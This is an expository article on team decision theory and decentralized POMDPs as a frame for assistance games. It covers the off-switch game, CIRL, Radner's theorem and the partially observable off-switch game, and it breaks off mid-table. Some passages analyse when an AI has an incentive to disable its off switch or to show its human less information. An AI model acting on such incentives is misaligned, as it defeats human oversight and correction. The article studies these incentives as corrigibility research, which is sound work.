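# Team decision theory and decentralized POMDPs as the formal frame for assistance games

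## Assistance games: a shared goal and unequal information

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work toward one goal that only the person knows. The assistant begins with a probability distribution over the goals she might have, and learns more by watching what she does. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on her actual goal. Neither can therefore gain at the other's expense, and the difficulty comes from the difference in what they know.

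AI safety researchers took up the model because people are bad at writing down what they want. AI systems are usually built to maximize a fixed objective. If that objective is slightly wrong, a capable system will pursue the wrong thing effectively and have a reason to resist correction. In an assistance game, the objective is unknown to the system, and the person's behavior is evidence about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the two papers that gave the model its present form, told Filan (2021) in an interview that assistance games are mainly an analytical tool, and that building current systems as solutions to them would not by itself do much about the largest risks.

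Economists and control theorists had studied problems of this kind since the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the "team" as a particularly simple form of organization. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but may act on different information. Mahajan and Yüksel explain in *Team Decision Theory* that, for control engineers, the members are controllers, such as those in a large power grid, that see only local data.

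### Policies, best responses and equilibria

In a simple example, a person and her assistant keep shared notes, and each must choose a file format, A or B, without seeing the other's choice. The outcome is worth 10 if both choose A and 6 if both choose B. If they choose different formats, the notes are unreadable.

| | Assistant picks A | Assistant picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Person picks A** | 10 | 0 |
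| **Person picks B** | 0 | 6 |

Each cell holds a single number because both members receive the same payoff. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. Here nobody observes anything, so a policy is a choice of format, or a probability of choosing each. A *joint policy* consists of one policy for each member. Its *expected payoff* is the average of the payoffs, weighted by how likely each is. If the person picks A with probability $p$ and the assistant picks A with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $10pq + 6(1-p)(1-q)$.

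A *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the partner. Against a person who picks A with probability $p$, the assistant earns $10p$ from A and $6(1-p)$ from B, so A is the best response whenever $p$ exceeds 3/8. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which each member's policy is a best response to the other's. Both matching cells qualify. At (B, B) the payoff is 6, and a member who switches to A alone brings it down to 0. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which both randomize and pick A with probability 3/8. It is worth only 3.75.)

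Only (A, A) is *team-optimal*, meaning that no other joint policy has a higher expected payoff. A team-optimal joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because if one member could improve on it alone, the result would be a better joint policy. Some Nash equilibria, such as (B, B), are not team-optimal. Team theorists call a joint policy "person-by-person optimal" if no single member can improve it, which with a common payoff is the same as being a Nash equilibrium.

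### The off-switch game

The best-known assistance game is about whether a machine will let someone turn it off. A machine usually cannot achieve a fixed objective after it is shut down, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if survival is not part of that objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that works for the human's benefit but is unsure what that benefit is.

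The AI can take an action whose value to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off.

| | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acts at once** | $U$ | $U$ |
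| **AI waits** | 0 | $U$ |
| **AI switches itself off** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the human is rational in the sense that she allows the action exactly when $U \geq 0$. Write $G$ for the part of the AI's expected payoff that comes from good cases (the average of $U$ where it is positive, times the probability that it is positive) and $L$ for the size of the part that comes from bad cases. Acting at once is worth $G - L$ and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth $G$, because the human lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones. So waiting beats acting by $L$ and beats switching off by $G$, and its advantage over the better of the two is

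$$\Delta = \min(G, L).$$

This is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the AI thinks both a good and a bad outcome are possible. That is the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who compare it to the classical result that free information never has negative expected value. The AI learns the sign of $U$ from the human's choice and needs no other information.

In Stuart Russell's example, which Neth (2025) retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant's belief about the value of the booking is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the human says yes with probability 0.6, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the belief instead runs from −10 to 90, the assistant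 is 90% sure the human will like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by 0.5.

That half point matters once the human can make mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the value of $U$. Waiting is then worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$, and it beats acting only if $\varepsilon < L/(G+L)$. With the first belief, $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 8, so the assistant should ask as long as she errs less than about 31% of the time. With the second, $G$ is 40.5 and $L$ is 0.5, so it should book without asking if she errs more than about 1.2% of the time. The same calculation applies if the human is perfectly rational but her "yes" or "no" is garbled on the way to the assistant, which Neth gives as one reason deference might fail. Another is that the theorem assumes an AI that maximizes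 expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI without those properties may not value the information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which the human mostly slips when little is at stake. If the AI's belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

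where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action of value $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the AI's own best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow the value of the action. The second is what interruptions would cost if they came at random, like lightning. Their example of a case where the second term should win is an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool: the car knows what it is supposed to do, and the passenger should not have a big red button.

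Making the AI as unsure as possible can reduce the value it produces. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, this value was highest when the AI's uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, and it fell when the designers inflated the uncertainty to get more deference.

The off-switch game also has a bad equilibrium, like (B, B) in the table of file formats. Take the first hotel belief, and suppose the human's policy is to press the switch every time the AI asks. Asking is then worth 0 and booking is worth 10, so the AI's best response is to book without asking. Since the AI never asks, the human's policy doesn't affect the payoff. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, so they get 10 when they could have had 18. The theorem rules out this outcome by assuming that the human would choose sensibly if asked, which seems a mild assumption for a single yes-or-no decision.

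### The general game

The off-switch game ends after one decision by each side. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the version that runs over many steps. It is named after inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring someone's goals from their behavior. An earlier model, the hidden-goal decision process (Alan Fern and colleagues, 2014), also had an assistant that infers a user's goal, but it treated the user as part of the environment. In the 2016 game, the user is a player who can choose her actions with the assistant in mind.

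In words, the game needs a set of situations the world can be in, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next situation after each pair of actions. It needs a list of possible goals and a reward function that scores what happens under each of them. Finally it needs a starting distribution over situations and goals, which both players know, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. As a tuple:

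$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of world states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the transition rule, $\Theta$ is the set of reward parameters $\theta$, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the common reward, $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the starting distribution and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Chance draws $s_0$ and $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. At each step both see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other chose. The robot's policy may depend on everything it has seen so far, but it does not get to see the rewards as they come in, since otherwise it could often work out $\theta$ from its score. Write $r_t$ for the common reward at step $t$. The expected payoff of a joint policy is then

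$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right].$$

A best response for the robot maximizes $J$ with $\pi^H$ held fixed, and a team-optimal pair maximizes $J$ over both policies at once.

The 2016 paper gives a toy example in which a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ uniform between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. A robot that knows this policy and sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ averages 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so its best response is to make staples. If the human makes one of each, $\theta$ averages 1/2, and fifty of each (worth 50)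 beats ninety of either (worth 45). The robot's output is worth about 67 on average, against 50 for a robot that ignores the human.

The pair is still not an equilibrium, because the human can do better against this robot. At $\theta = 0.4$, she follows her policy and makes one of each, which yields 1 + 50 = 51. Making two staples would yield 1.2 + 54 = 55.2.

In this game $\theta$ is the only thing either player knows that the other doesn't. Real assistants see plenty that their users do not, and the reverse. The *partially observable assistance game*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues defined in 2020, allows for this by giving each player private observations of the world. The human might know which operating system her computer runs while the assistant knows which one its code will work on, as in the version of the off-switch game that Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study in *The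 Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, write the general game as

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^A\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, \{\Omega^H, \Omega^A\}, O, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

The superscript $A$ now stands for the assistant. The model adds $\Omega^H$ and $\Omega^A$, the sets of observations each player might receive, and $O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$, the probability of each pair of observations given the new state and the two actions. A player's policy now maps its own history of observations and actions to its next action, and the human's policy can also depend on $\theta$. Because the actions appear in $O$, each player can affect what the other observes. This model is a two-player decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or *Dec-POMDP*, which is a team problem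 over many time steps in which each agent sees only its own observations.

### Three separate questions

Three questions about any of these games are easy to confuse: what the best joint policy is, how hard it is to compute, and whether two agents who choose or learn separately will end up with it.

The best joint policy depends only on the game, not on whether anyone can compute it. The off-switch theorem shows that, given a rational human, the pair can do no better than to have the AI wait. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete for general Dec-POMDPs, so no method is fast on all cases, although narrower games can be much easier. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a special class of games in which a single round of best responses reaches an optimal equilibrium. Approximate methods have also advanced, from games with around ten possible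 goals or fewer to games with roughly $10^{400}$ in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

Even if an optimal policy pair has been computed, only the assistant can be programmed to follow its half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in 2016 that computing such a pair for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is "not the same as 'solving' a CIRL game." The optimal pair is the best the human and assistant could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$. In their conclusion, they call it "clearly infeasible" to program both sides that way, and leave open how two independent agents would arrive at policies that fit each other.

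Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* argues that coordination problems spread backward through a decision process. If two agents don't know whether they will coordinate in a situation, they can't tell what that situation is worth. For example, a person deciding whether to start sharing notes with an assistant would need to know whether the file-format game that follows is worth 10, 6 or 0.

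Hadfield-Menell told Filan that equilibria in these games need careful thought. A human and a robot could in principle do extremely well by agreeing on a code in which the human's movements convey her whole reward function. But if the robot decodes them with a slightly different code, there is no limit to how badly it can do, and it might even minimize what she wanted to maximize. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how separate learners fare when a human and an assistant repeatedly play a one-round game. It measures their performance by joint regret, which is how far their reward falls short of what the best joint policy would have achieved.

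## Marschak and Radner's theory of teams

In a manufacturing company, the sales office knows the orders, the warehouse knows the stock and the factory knows which machines are down. Sharing everything would take too long, so each office acts on partial knowledge. Jacob Marschak, an economist at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, wanted a theory of how such an organization should work. In the 1955 paper that introduced teams, he traced the attempt to the economic theory of the firm and to newer theories of statistical decisions, games and communication. The Office of Naval Research, especially its Logistics Branch, encouraged the work.

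Radner (2018) describes two problems in the theory of teams: how to distribute decisions and information among the members, and which decision rules are efficient given that distribution. In an assistance game, the distribution is already fixed (the human knows the goal and the assistant doesn't), so only the second problem remains.

Principal-agent theory, which economists also use to study organizations, drops the assumption of a common goal. The principal, such as an employer, hires an agent who has other goals and who knows or does things that the principal can't observe. In *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, Eric Maskin explains that in both team theory and incentive theory, economists usually look for the rule that maximizes an expected payoff given everyone's signals. Incentive theory has the extra problem that the signals are private, so people may not report them truthfully.

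Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, set that problem aside by imagining a systems engineer who programs computers, linked by channels of limited capacity, to run a group of production units. The computers follow whatever rules the engineer gives them, but people often don't. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, writes that team theory was little used for more than a decade while principal-agent theory dominated.

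### The static team

In a static team, each of $n$ members acts once. Chance first draws a state $\omega$, which includes everything relevant that the members don't control, from a prior distribution that they all know. Member $i$ observes $y_i = \eta_i(\omega)$ and takes the action $u_i = \pi_i(y_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is that member's policy. The team then pays a cost $c(u_1, \dots, u_n, \omega)$. (Control theorists usually minimize a cost where economists maximize a payoff. One is the negative of the other.) The expected cost of a joint policy $\pi$ is

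$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(\pi_1(y_1), \dots, \pi_n(y_n), \omega)\right].$$

The functions $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n$ make up the *information structure*. They can describe noisy observations, because the noise can be part of $\omega$. The team is static because the functions depend on $\omega$ alone, so nobody's action changes what anybody sees.

A person who saw all the observations could choose the best actions separately for each combination. A team can't, because member 1 sees only $y_1$ and has to choose one action for every $y_2$ that might occur with it. How good that action is also depends on what member 2 does at each of those values of $y_2$, so each member's policy has to be chosen with the other's in mind.

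Checking directly that a joint policy is team-optimal means comparing it with every other joint policy. It is much easier to check one member at a time. In symbols, a joint policy $\pi^*$ is person-by-person optimal if, for every member $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$,

$$J(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \leq J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*),$$

where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for everyone else's policies. If the cost is smooth and actions are real numbers, calculus gives a simpler test. Holding the others' policies fixed, a small change in $u_i$ should make no difference on average, given what member $i$ has seen:

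$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial c}{\partial u_i}(\pi^*(y), \omega) \,\Big|\, y_i\right] = 0 \quad \text{for each } i \text{ and (almost) every } y_i.$$

This is the *stationarity condition*. Each member needs only their own observation and the others' policies to check it.

### Radner's theorem

The file-format game has an equilibrium worth 6 when the team could have had 10, so passing the one-at-a-time test is not enough in general. Radner found conditions under which it is. Radner and Marschak (1955), in *Team Decision Problems*, set out the work in a 77-page discussion paper, and the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* published it in 1962. As Ui restates the theorem, a joint policy that satisfies the stationarity condition is team-optimal if:

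- the cost is convex in all the actions together, and differentiable, in almost every state;
- the expected cost has a finite lower bound;
- the expected cost stays finite under small changes to the policy.

Observations must also be independent of actions, which is part of the definition of a static team. When costs are smooth and actions are unrestricted, every person-by-person optimal policy satisfies the stationarity condition and is therefore team-optimal.

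The proof is short. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane. So if $\pi^*$ satisfies the stationarity condition and $\pi$ is any other joint policy, then in each state

$$c(\pi(y), \omega) \geq c(\pi^*(y), \omega) + \sum_i \frac{\partial c}{\partial u_i}(\pi^*(y), \omega)\,\left[\pi_i(y_i) - \pi_i^*(y_i)\right].$$

We now average over states. The bracket in the term for member $i$ depends only on $y_i$, so once $y_i$ is fixed, the bracket is a constant multiplying the average of $\partial c / \partial u_i$ given $y_i$. The stationarity condition makes that average zero, so every term in the sum vanishes and $J(\pi) \geq J(\pi^*)$.

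This argument uses all the main conditions. Convexity gives the inequality, and smoothness gives a single tangent plane whose slopes the members can check one at a time. The argument also compares the two joint policies at the same observations $y$, which would make no sense if changing member 1's policy changed what member 2 saw. The finiteness conditions ensure that the averages exist. Radner's original version of the last condition is hard to verify. Ui gives a more convenient one from Krainak, Speyer and Marcus (1982), which requires only that the average of each term in the sum exists for every rival policy with finite expected cost.

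If someone in a smooth, round valley can walk only north–south or east–west, and neither direction leads downhill, they are at the bottom. The theorem extends this to a team, where each direction corresponds to one member's whole policy and each member can change only their own.

### Two factories

Two factories make the same product. Demand differs from its usual level by $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Factory $i$ sees $y_i = x + w_i$, where the error $w_i$ is independent of everything else and also has mean 0 and variance 1. All the variables are normally distributed. Each factory chooses how far to move its output from the usual level, and the team wants to minimize

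$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[u_1^2 + u_2^2 + u_1u_2 - 2x(u_1+u_2)\right].$$

The squared terms penalize large changes, and the last term rewards changes in the direction of demand. The product $u_1u_2$ makes an increase at one factory less useful when the other has also increased its output.

For factory 1, the derivative of the cost is $2u_1 + u_2 - 2x$, so the stationarity condition is

$$2u_1 + \mathbb{E}[u_2 \mid y_1] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid y_1] = 0.$$

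Half the variance of $y_1$ comes from demand and half from noise, so $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y_1] = y_1/2$. The best guess of the other factory's observation is also $y_1/2$, because that factory's error averages zero. If both factories use $u_i = ky_i$, the condition becomes $2k + k/2 - 1 = 0$, which gives $k = 0.4$.

Since $\mathbb{E}[y_i^2] = 2$, $\mathbb{E}[y_1y_2] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[xy_i] = 1$, the expected cost with $u_i = ky_i$ is $4k^2 + k^2 - 4k = 5k^2 - 4k$, which is −0.80 at $k = 0.4$. This calculation considers only rules of the form $ky$, but the cost is convex and smooth and the rule with $k = 0.4$ satisfies the stationarity condition, so by Radner's theorem no other pair of rules can do better.

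If each factory assumes the other will leave output unchanged, it minimizes $u^2 - 2xu$ and chooses $u = 0.5y$. Together they overreact to demand, and the cost is −0.75.

If the factories pool their observations, their best estimate of demand is $(y_1+y_2)/3$, which has variance 2/3. Each factory's best action when $x$ is known is $2x/3$, so each now chooses two thirds of the estimate.

| What each factory uses | Best rule, except where noted | Expected cost |
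|---|---|---|
| No observation | $0$ | 0 |
| Its own observation, ignoring the partner | $0.5y_i$ (not the best) | −0.750 |
| Its own observation | $0.4y_i$ | −0.800 |
| Both observations | $\tfrac{2}{9}(y_1+y_2)$ | −0.889 |
| The true value of $x$ | $\tfrac{2}{3}x$ | −1.333 |

Taking the partner into account improves the team's result by 0.05, and pooling the observations improves it by another 0.089. The factories can also find the team rule by taking turns, each choosing the best response to the other's current rule. If one factory uses $ky$, the other's best response is $(0.5 - k/4)y$. Starting from 0.5, the next coefficients are 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, and each step cuts the distance from the team rule's coefficient of 0.4 by a factor of four.

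The same method works for any team with a quadratic cost and normally distributed variables. Write the cost as

$$c = \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}u_iu_j - 2\sum_i \theta_i u_i,$$

where the $q_{ij}$ are constants that form a symmetric, positive definite matrix (which makes the cost strictly convex) and $\theta_i$ is an uncertain quantity, like demand, that affects member $i$'s best action. The stationarity condition is

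$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_j(y_j) \mid y_i] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_i \mid y_i].$$

For jointly normal variables, the expectation of one given another is a linear function. So if everyone else uses a linear rule, member $i$'s best response is linear too. With all means set to zero and $\pi_i(y_i) = b_i^\top y_i$, the coefficients solve

$$\sum_j q_{ij}C_{ij}b_j = G_i,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of $y_i$ with $y_j$ and $G_i$ is the covariance of $y_i$ with $\theta_i$. For the factories, $q_{11} = 1$, $q_{12} = 1/2$, $C_{11} = 2$, $C_{12} = 1$ and $G_1 = 1$, so the equation is $2b + b/2 = 1$ and again $b = 0.4$. A hundred members with one measurement each would need to solve a hundred linear equations, and the solution is the unique team-optimal policy.

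### Where the theorem stops

The cost has to be convex in all the actions together, which is a stronger requirement than being convex in each one. Suppose the factories' cost contained $3u_1u_2$ in place of $u_1u_2$. The stationarity condition would then give $u_i = \tfrac{2}{7}y_i$, at a cost of −0.571. Each factory's own problem is still convex, so neither can improve on this alone. But if one factory raised its output by 1 and the other lowered it by 1, regardless of what they saw, the cost would be $1 + 1 - 3 = -1$. With changes of $t$ and $-t$ it is $-t^2$, so no best joint policy exists. (This is unrealistic for factories, which can't cut output forever, but putting limits on output wouldn't make the joint cost convex.)

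Smoothness matters too. Suppose two people each prepare half of a report, each choosing an effort between 0 and 1, and the report's value is the smaller of the two efforts. This payoff is concave, so its negative is a convex cost. But if both stop at 0.3, neither can raise the value by working harder alone, even though both would be better off at 1. The payoff has a kink wherever the two efforts are equal, and the pair can get stuck at any of these points below 1.

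Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) showed how to handle an example whose payoff consists of flat pieces joined at such creases. Linear programming optimizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For the report, the program would maximize $z$ subject to $z \leq u_1$, $z \leq u_2$ and the limits on effort. It adjusts both efforts at once, so it finds the solution at 1.

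The same problem arises with discrete choices. Two operators each look after one of a website's two servers. Each can move their server to a backup network or leave it where it is. The main network has failed with probability 1/2, and each operator has a monitor that is right 90% of the time. The monitors' errors are independent.

| | Operator 2 moves | Operator 2 stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator 1 moves** | 10 if the network has failed, −10 if not | −5 |
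| **Operator 1 stays** | −5 | 0 |

Suppose both operators move when their monitor reports a failure. If the network has failed, both move with probability 0.81 and only one moves with probability 0.18, for an average of 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2. If the network is fine, both move with probability 0.01 and only one moves with probability 0.18, for an average of −0.1 − 0.9 = −1. The overall average is 3.1, and no other joint policy does better.

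But it is also person-by-person optimal for both operators to always ignore their monitors and stay, which gives a payoff of 0. If one operator starts following the monitor while the other always stays, this can only split the website, and the average payoff falls to −2.5. So neither operator has a reason to use the monitor, even though both have good information about the network.

Letting the members randomize makes their choices continuous, but the theorem still doesn't apply. In the file-format game, the expected payoff is a smooth function of the two members' probabilities of picking A, but it isn't concave. If both probabilities rise together from 0 to 1, the payoff falls from 6 to 3.75 before it climbs to 10. Both derivatives are zero only at the randomized equilibrium, the worst of the three equilibria. The other two are at the corners, and partners who learn separately can end up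 at the one with a payoff of 6.

Finding the best joint policy is also computationally hard in general. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts Radner's linear solution with Tsitsiklis and Athans's proof that the general static problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Finally, the theorem doesn't cover teams in which one member's action affects what another sees. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that linear rules can then fail to be optimal, even with quadratic costs and normal noise. They remain optimal if the information is "partially nested", which Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues define to mean that each member always has access to the information of anyone whose actions affect what that member knows.

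### What information is worth to a team

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell showed that, for a single decision-maker, information source A is at least as good as source B for every decision exactly when someone could imitate B by adding noise to A's output, without knowing the true state. Statisticians call the added noise a *garbling*. For example, a monitor that is right 90% of the time is at least as good as one that is right 74% of the time, because reversing the better monitor's reading with probability 0.2 gives a reading that is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

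A team that plays its best joint policy can't lose from an extra observation either, since the member who receives it can ignore it. This guarantee depends on the members sharing a goal. Ui cites Morris and Shin (2002) on a game in which people want their actions to be close both to the truth and to each other's actions. More accurate private information always helps them as a group, but more accurate public information can make them worse off.

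Comparing whole information structures is harder, because an observation can both tell a member about the state and help members correlate their actions. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, extended Blackwell's comparison to players with a common goal. Garber and colleagues apply the 2010 theorem to off-switch games with finitely many states and observations. One information structure is at least as good as another in optimal play, whatever the prior and payoffs, if and only if a *coordinated* garbling turns the first into the second.

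In a coordinated garbling, the members may first share a random draw that is independent of the state and their observations. Each member's observation then gets its own noise, which may depend on the draw but not on what the other member observed. For example, a shared coin flip might determine whether both observations are erased.

Without this restriction, adding noise could pass information from one member to another. Suppose member 1 sees a coin, member 2 sees nothing, and the team gets 1 if member 2 guesses the coin correctly. The team's best expected payoff is 1/2. Now suppose instead that member 1 sees nothing and member 2 sees a report of the coin that is right 90% of the time. Someone who had both original observations could produce the new ones by adding noise, and together the members now know less about the coin. But the team's expected payoff rises to 0.9, because the member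 who guesses now has information about the coin.

The shared draw does no such harm, because the team can fix its value in advance. The expected payoff of any joint policy under the noisier structure is an average over the possible values of the draw, so at least one value gives an expected payoff no lower than that average. Members with the better observations can agree on that value, add the corresponding noise themselves, and follow the same policy. They then do at least as well as the team with the noisier observations, so a coordinated garbling never improves the best payoff. The theorem also gives the converse, that if no coordinated garbling leads from one structure to the other, the second structure does better in some common-payoff problem.

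Many pairs of information structures are therefore not comparable, and which one is better depends on the payoff. Suppose the two factories either share one observation of demand, with noise of variance 1, or each have a separate observation of the same quality. Ui gives a general formula for such cases, following a comparison by Jacques Crémer. The table shows the lowest expected cost for each arrangement, first with the original cost function and then with the sign of the interaction reversed, so that an increase at one factory makes an increase at the other more useful.

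| Interaction term in the cost | One shared observation | Two separate observations |
|---|---|---|
| $+u_1u_2$ | −0.667 | −0.800 |
| $-u_1u_2$ | −2.000 | −1.333 |

With the original cost, separate observations are better because the factories make different mistakes, so they are less likely to overreact at the same time. With the sign reversed, moving together matters more, even if the factories are sometimes both wrong.

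A team also has to decide which messages are worth sending. Groves and Radner study a team of enterprise managers and a resource manager who divides a scarce input among them. Each enterprise has a quadratic production function with two uncertain parameters, which only its manager sees. One affects the value of the scarce input, and the other the manager's choice of production technique. The resource manager sees the total supply.

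Suppose the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise manager replies with the amount that would maximize the enterprise's profit at that price. Groves and Radner prove that the team then does exactly as well as if every enterprise manager had sent both parameters, because the resource manager only needs to know how much an extra unit of the input would be worth to each enterprise, and a single number is enough for that. Full communication among all members would do somewhat better, but under mild conditions the extra gain stays below a fixed limit no matter how many enterprises there are. The value of the price and demand messages grows at least in proportion to the number of enterprises, so in a large team these messages capture nearly all the value of full communication.

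All these results assume that the members choose their policies with each other in mind. If they don't, better information can raise the cost. Suppose the interaction term in the factories' cost rises to $1.8u_1u_2$, which keeps the cost convex, and each factory still assumes that the other will do nothing. With noisy observations, each chooses $0.5y_i$ and the cost is −0.55. If they learn $x$ exactly, both choose $x$, and the cost rises to $1 + 1 + 1.8 - 4 = -0.2$. The noise had led them to choose smaller actions, which partly made up for their ignoring each other. Under the team rule, the same information would have lowered the cost from −0.69 to −1.05.

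Garber and colleagues prove a similar result for off-switch games in which the human decides from her own observation alone, ignoring what she could infer from the AI's choice to wait, and the AI plays a best response to her policy. In these games, giving the AI better observations never lowers the payoff, but giving the human better observations sometimes does. An assistant that could choose what she sees might therefore have a reason to show her less.

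## The off-switch game with private information as a two-person team

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows and also what the action is worth to her. The partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues gives the AI private information too, and almost every part of it corresponds to a part of the static team in the previous section.

### The game as a static team

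Chance draws a state $S$ from a prior that both players know. The human then observes $o^H$ and the AI observes $o^A$, with probabilities that depend on $S$. The moves are the same as in the original game. Both players receive $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it doesn't.

| Static team | Partially observable off-switch game |
|---|---|
| State $\omega$ | $S$, together with any noise in the observations |
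| Observations $y_1$, $y_2$ | $o^H$, $o^A$ |
| Member 1's actions | Allow, press the switch |
| Member 2's actions | Act at once, wait, switch off |
| Cost $c$ | Minus the common payoff |

The human's preferences are part of the state, and she observes them, so a private preference has the same mathematical role as a private fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in a footnote that either can create a need for an off switch, because even an AI that knew the human's utility function exactly could make a disastrous choice if it lacked a key fact that she had.

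One feature of the game doesn't seem to fit. In a static team, nobody's action changes what anybody else sees, but here the human moves second and sees that the AI has waited. However, she only gets to choose when the AI waits, so the AI's move is always the same at that point. Her policy is just a list with one answer, allow or press, for each thing she might observe, and she could write the list before the game begins. The AI's policy is a similar list with three possible entries. The expected payoff of the two lists is

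$$J(\pi^H, \pi^A) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_o(S) + \alpha\,\big(u_a(S) - u_o(S)\big)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 if the AI acts at once, or if it waits and the human allows the action, and 0 otherwise. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, sets up a related game in this form from the start. The AI decides whether to ask, and at the same time the human decides whether she would step in if asked. Her decision has no effect unless the AI asks.

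The human can take the AI's reasons for waiting into account even if she writes the list in advance. Each of her answers affects the payoff only in the cases where the AI waits, so the best answer is the one with the highest average payoff over those cases, and waiting works as a one-bit message. The order of moves matters more for judging the game's inferior equilibria, such as those that depend on a human who would press the switch whenever the AI asked.

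Neither player needs to randomize. Suppose that in some team-optimal policy pair, the AI randomizes between waiting and acting after a certain observation. With the human's policy fixed, the expected payoff is an average of the two choices' expected payoffs, so the AI can always make the better choice after that observation without lowering the expected payoff. Repeating this step for the AI's other observations, and then for the human's, gives a deterministic pair that is still optimal. Garber and colleagues prove this for all finite games of this kind. They also show that if only one deterministic pair is optimal, no randomized pair is equally good.

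Tong reaches the same conclusion for the 2026 game with a different argument. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the AI asks when its private information is $i$. For each thing the human might know, her best response picks the largest of several quantities that are linear in the $x_i$, and the largest of several linear functions is convex. The team's payoff when she responds optimally is therefore convex in the $x_i$, and a convex function on a cube has a maximum at a corner, where every probability is 0 or 1.

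Radner's theorem requires a concave payoff (a convex cost), but the payoff here is convex. The team can therefore restrict its search to the corners, which are the deterministic policy pairs, but one corner can be better than all its neighbours and still not be the best. If the AI has $m$ possible observations and the human has $n$, there are $3^m 2^n$ pairs to compare. Deciding whether any of them reaches a given expected payoff is NP-complete in general, but with two observations each there are only 36 pairs.

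### The File Deletion game

Garber and colleagues' main example has exactly this size. A human asks her assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs from running the code are:

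| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0.

Suppose first that the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human should press the switch. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she should allow it. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

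To find the team optimum, take each of the human's four possible policies and work out the assistant's best response. If she presses on 1.0 and allows on 2.0, the assistant's options are worth the following amounts:

| | Run at once | Wait | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
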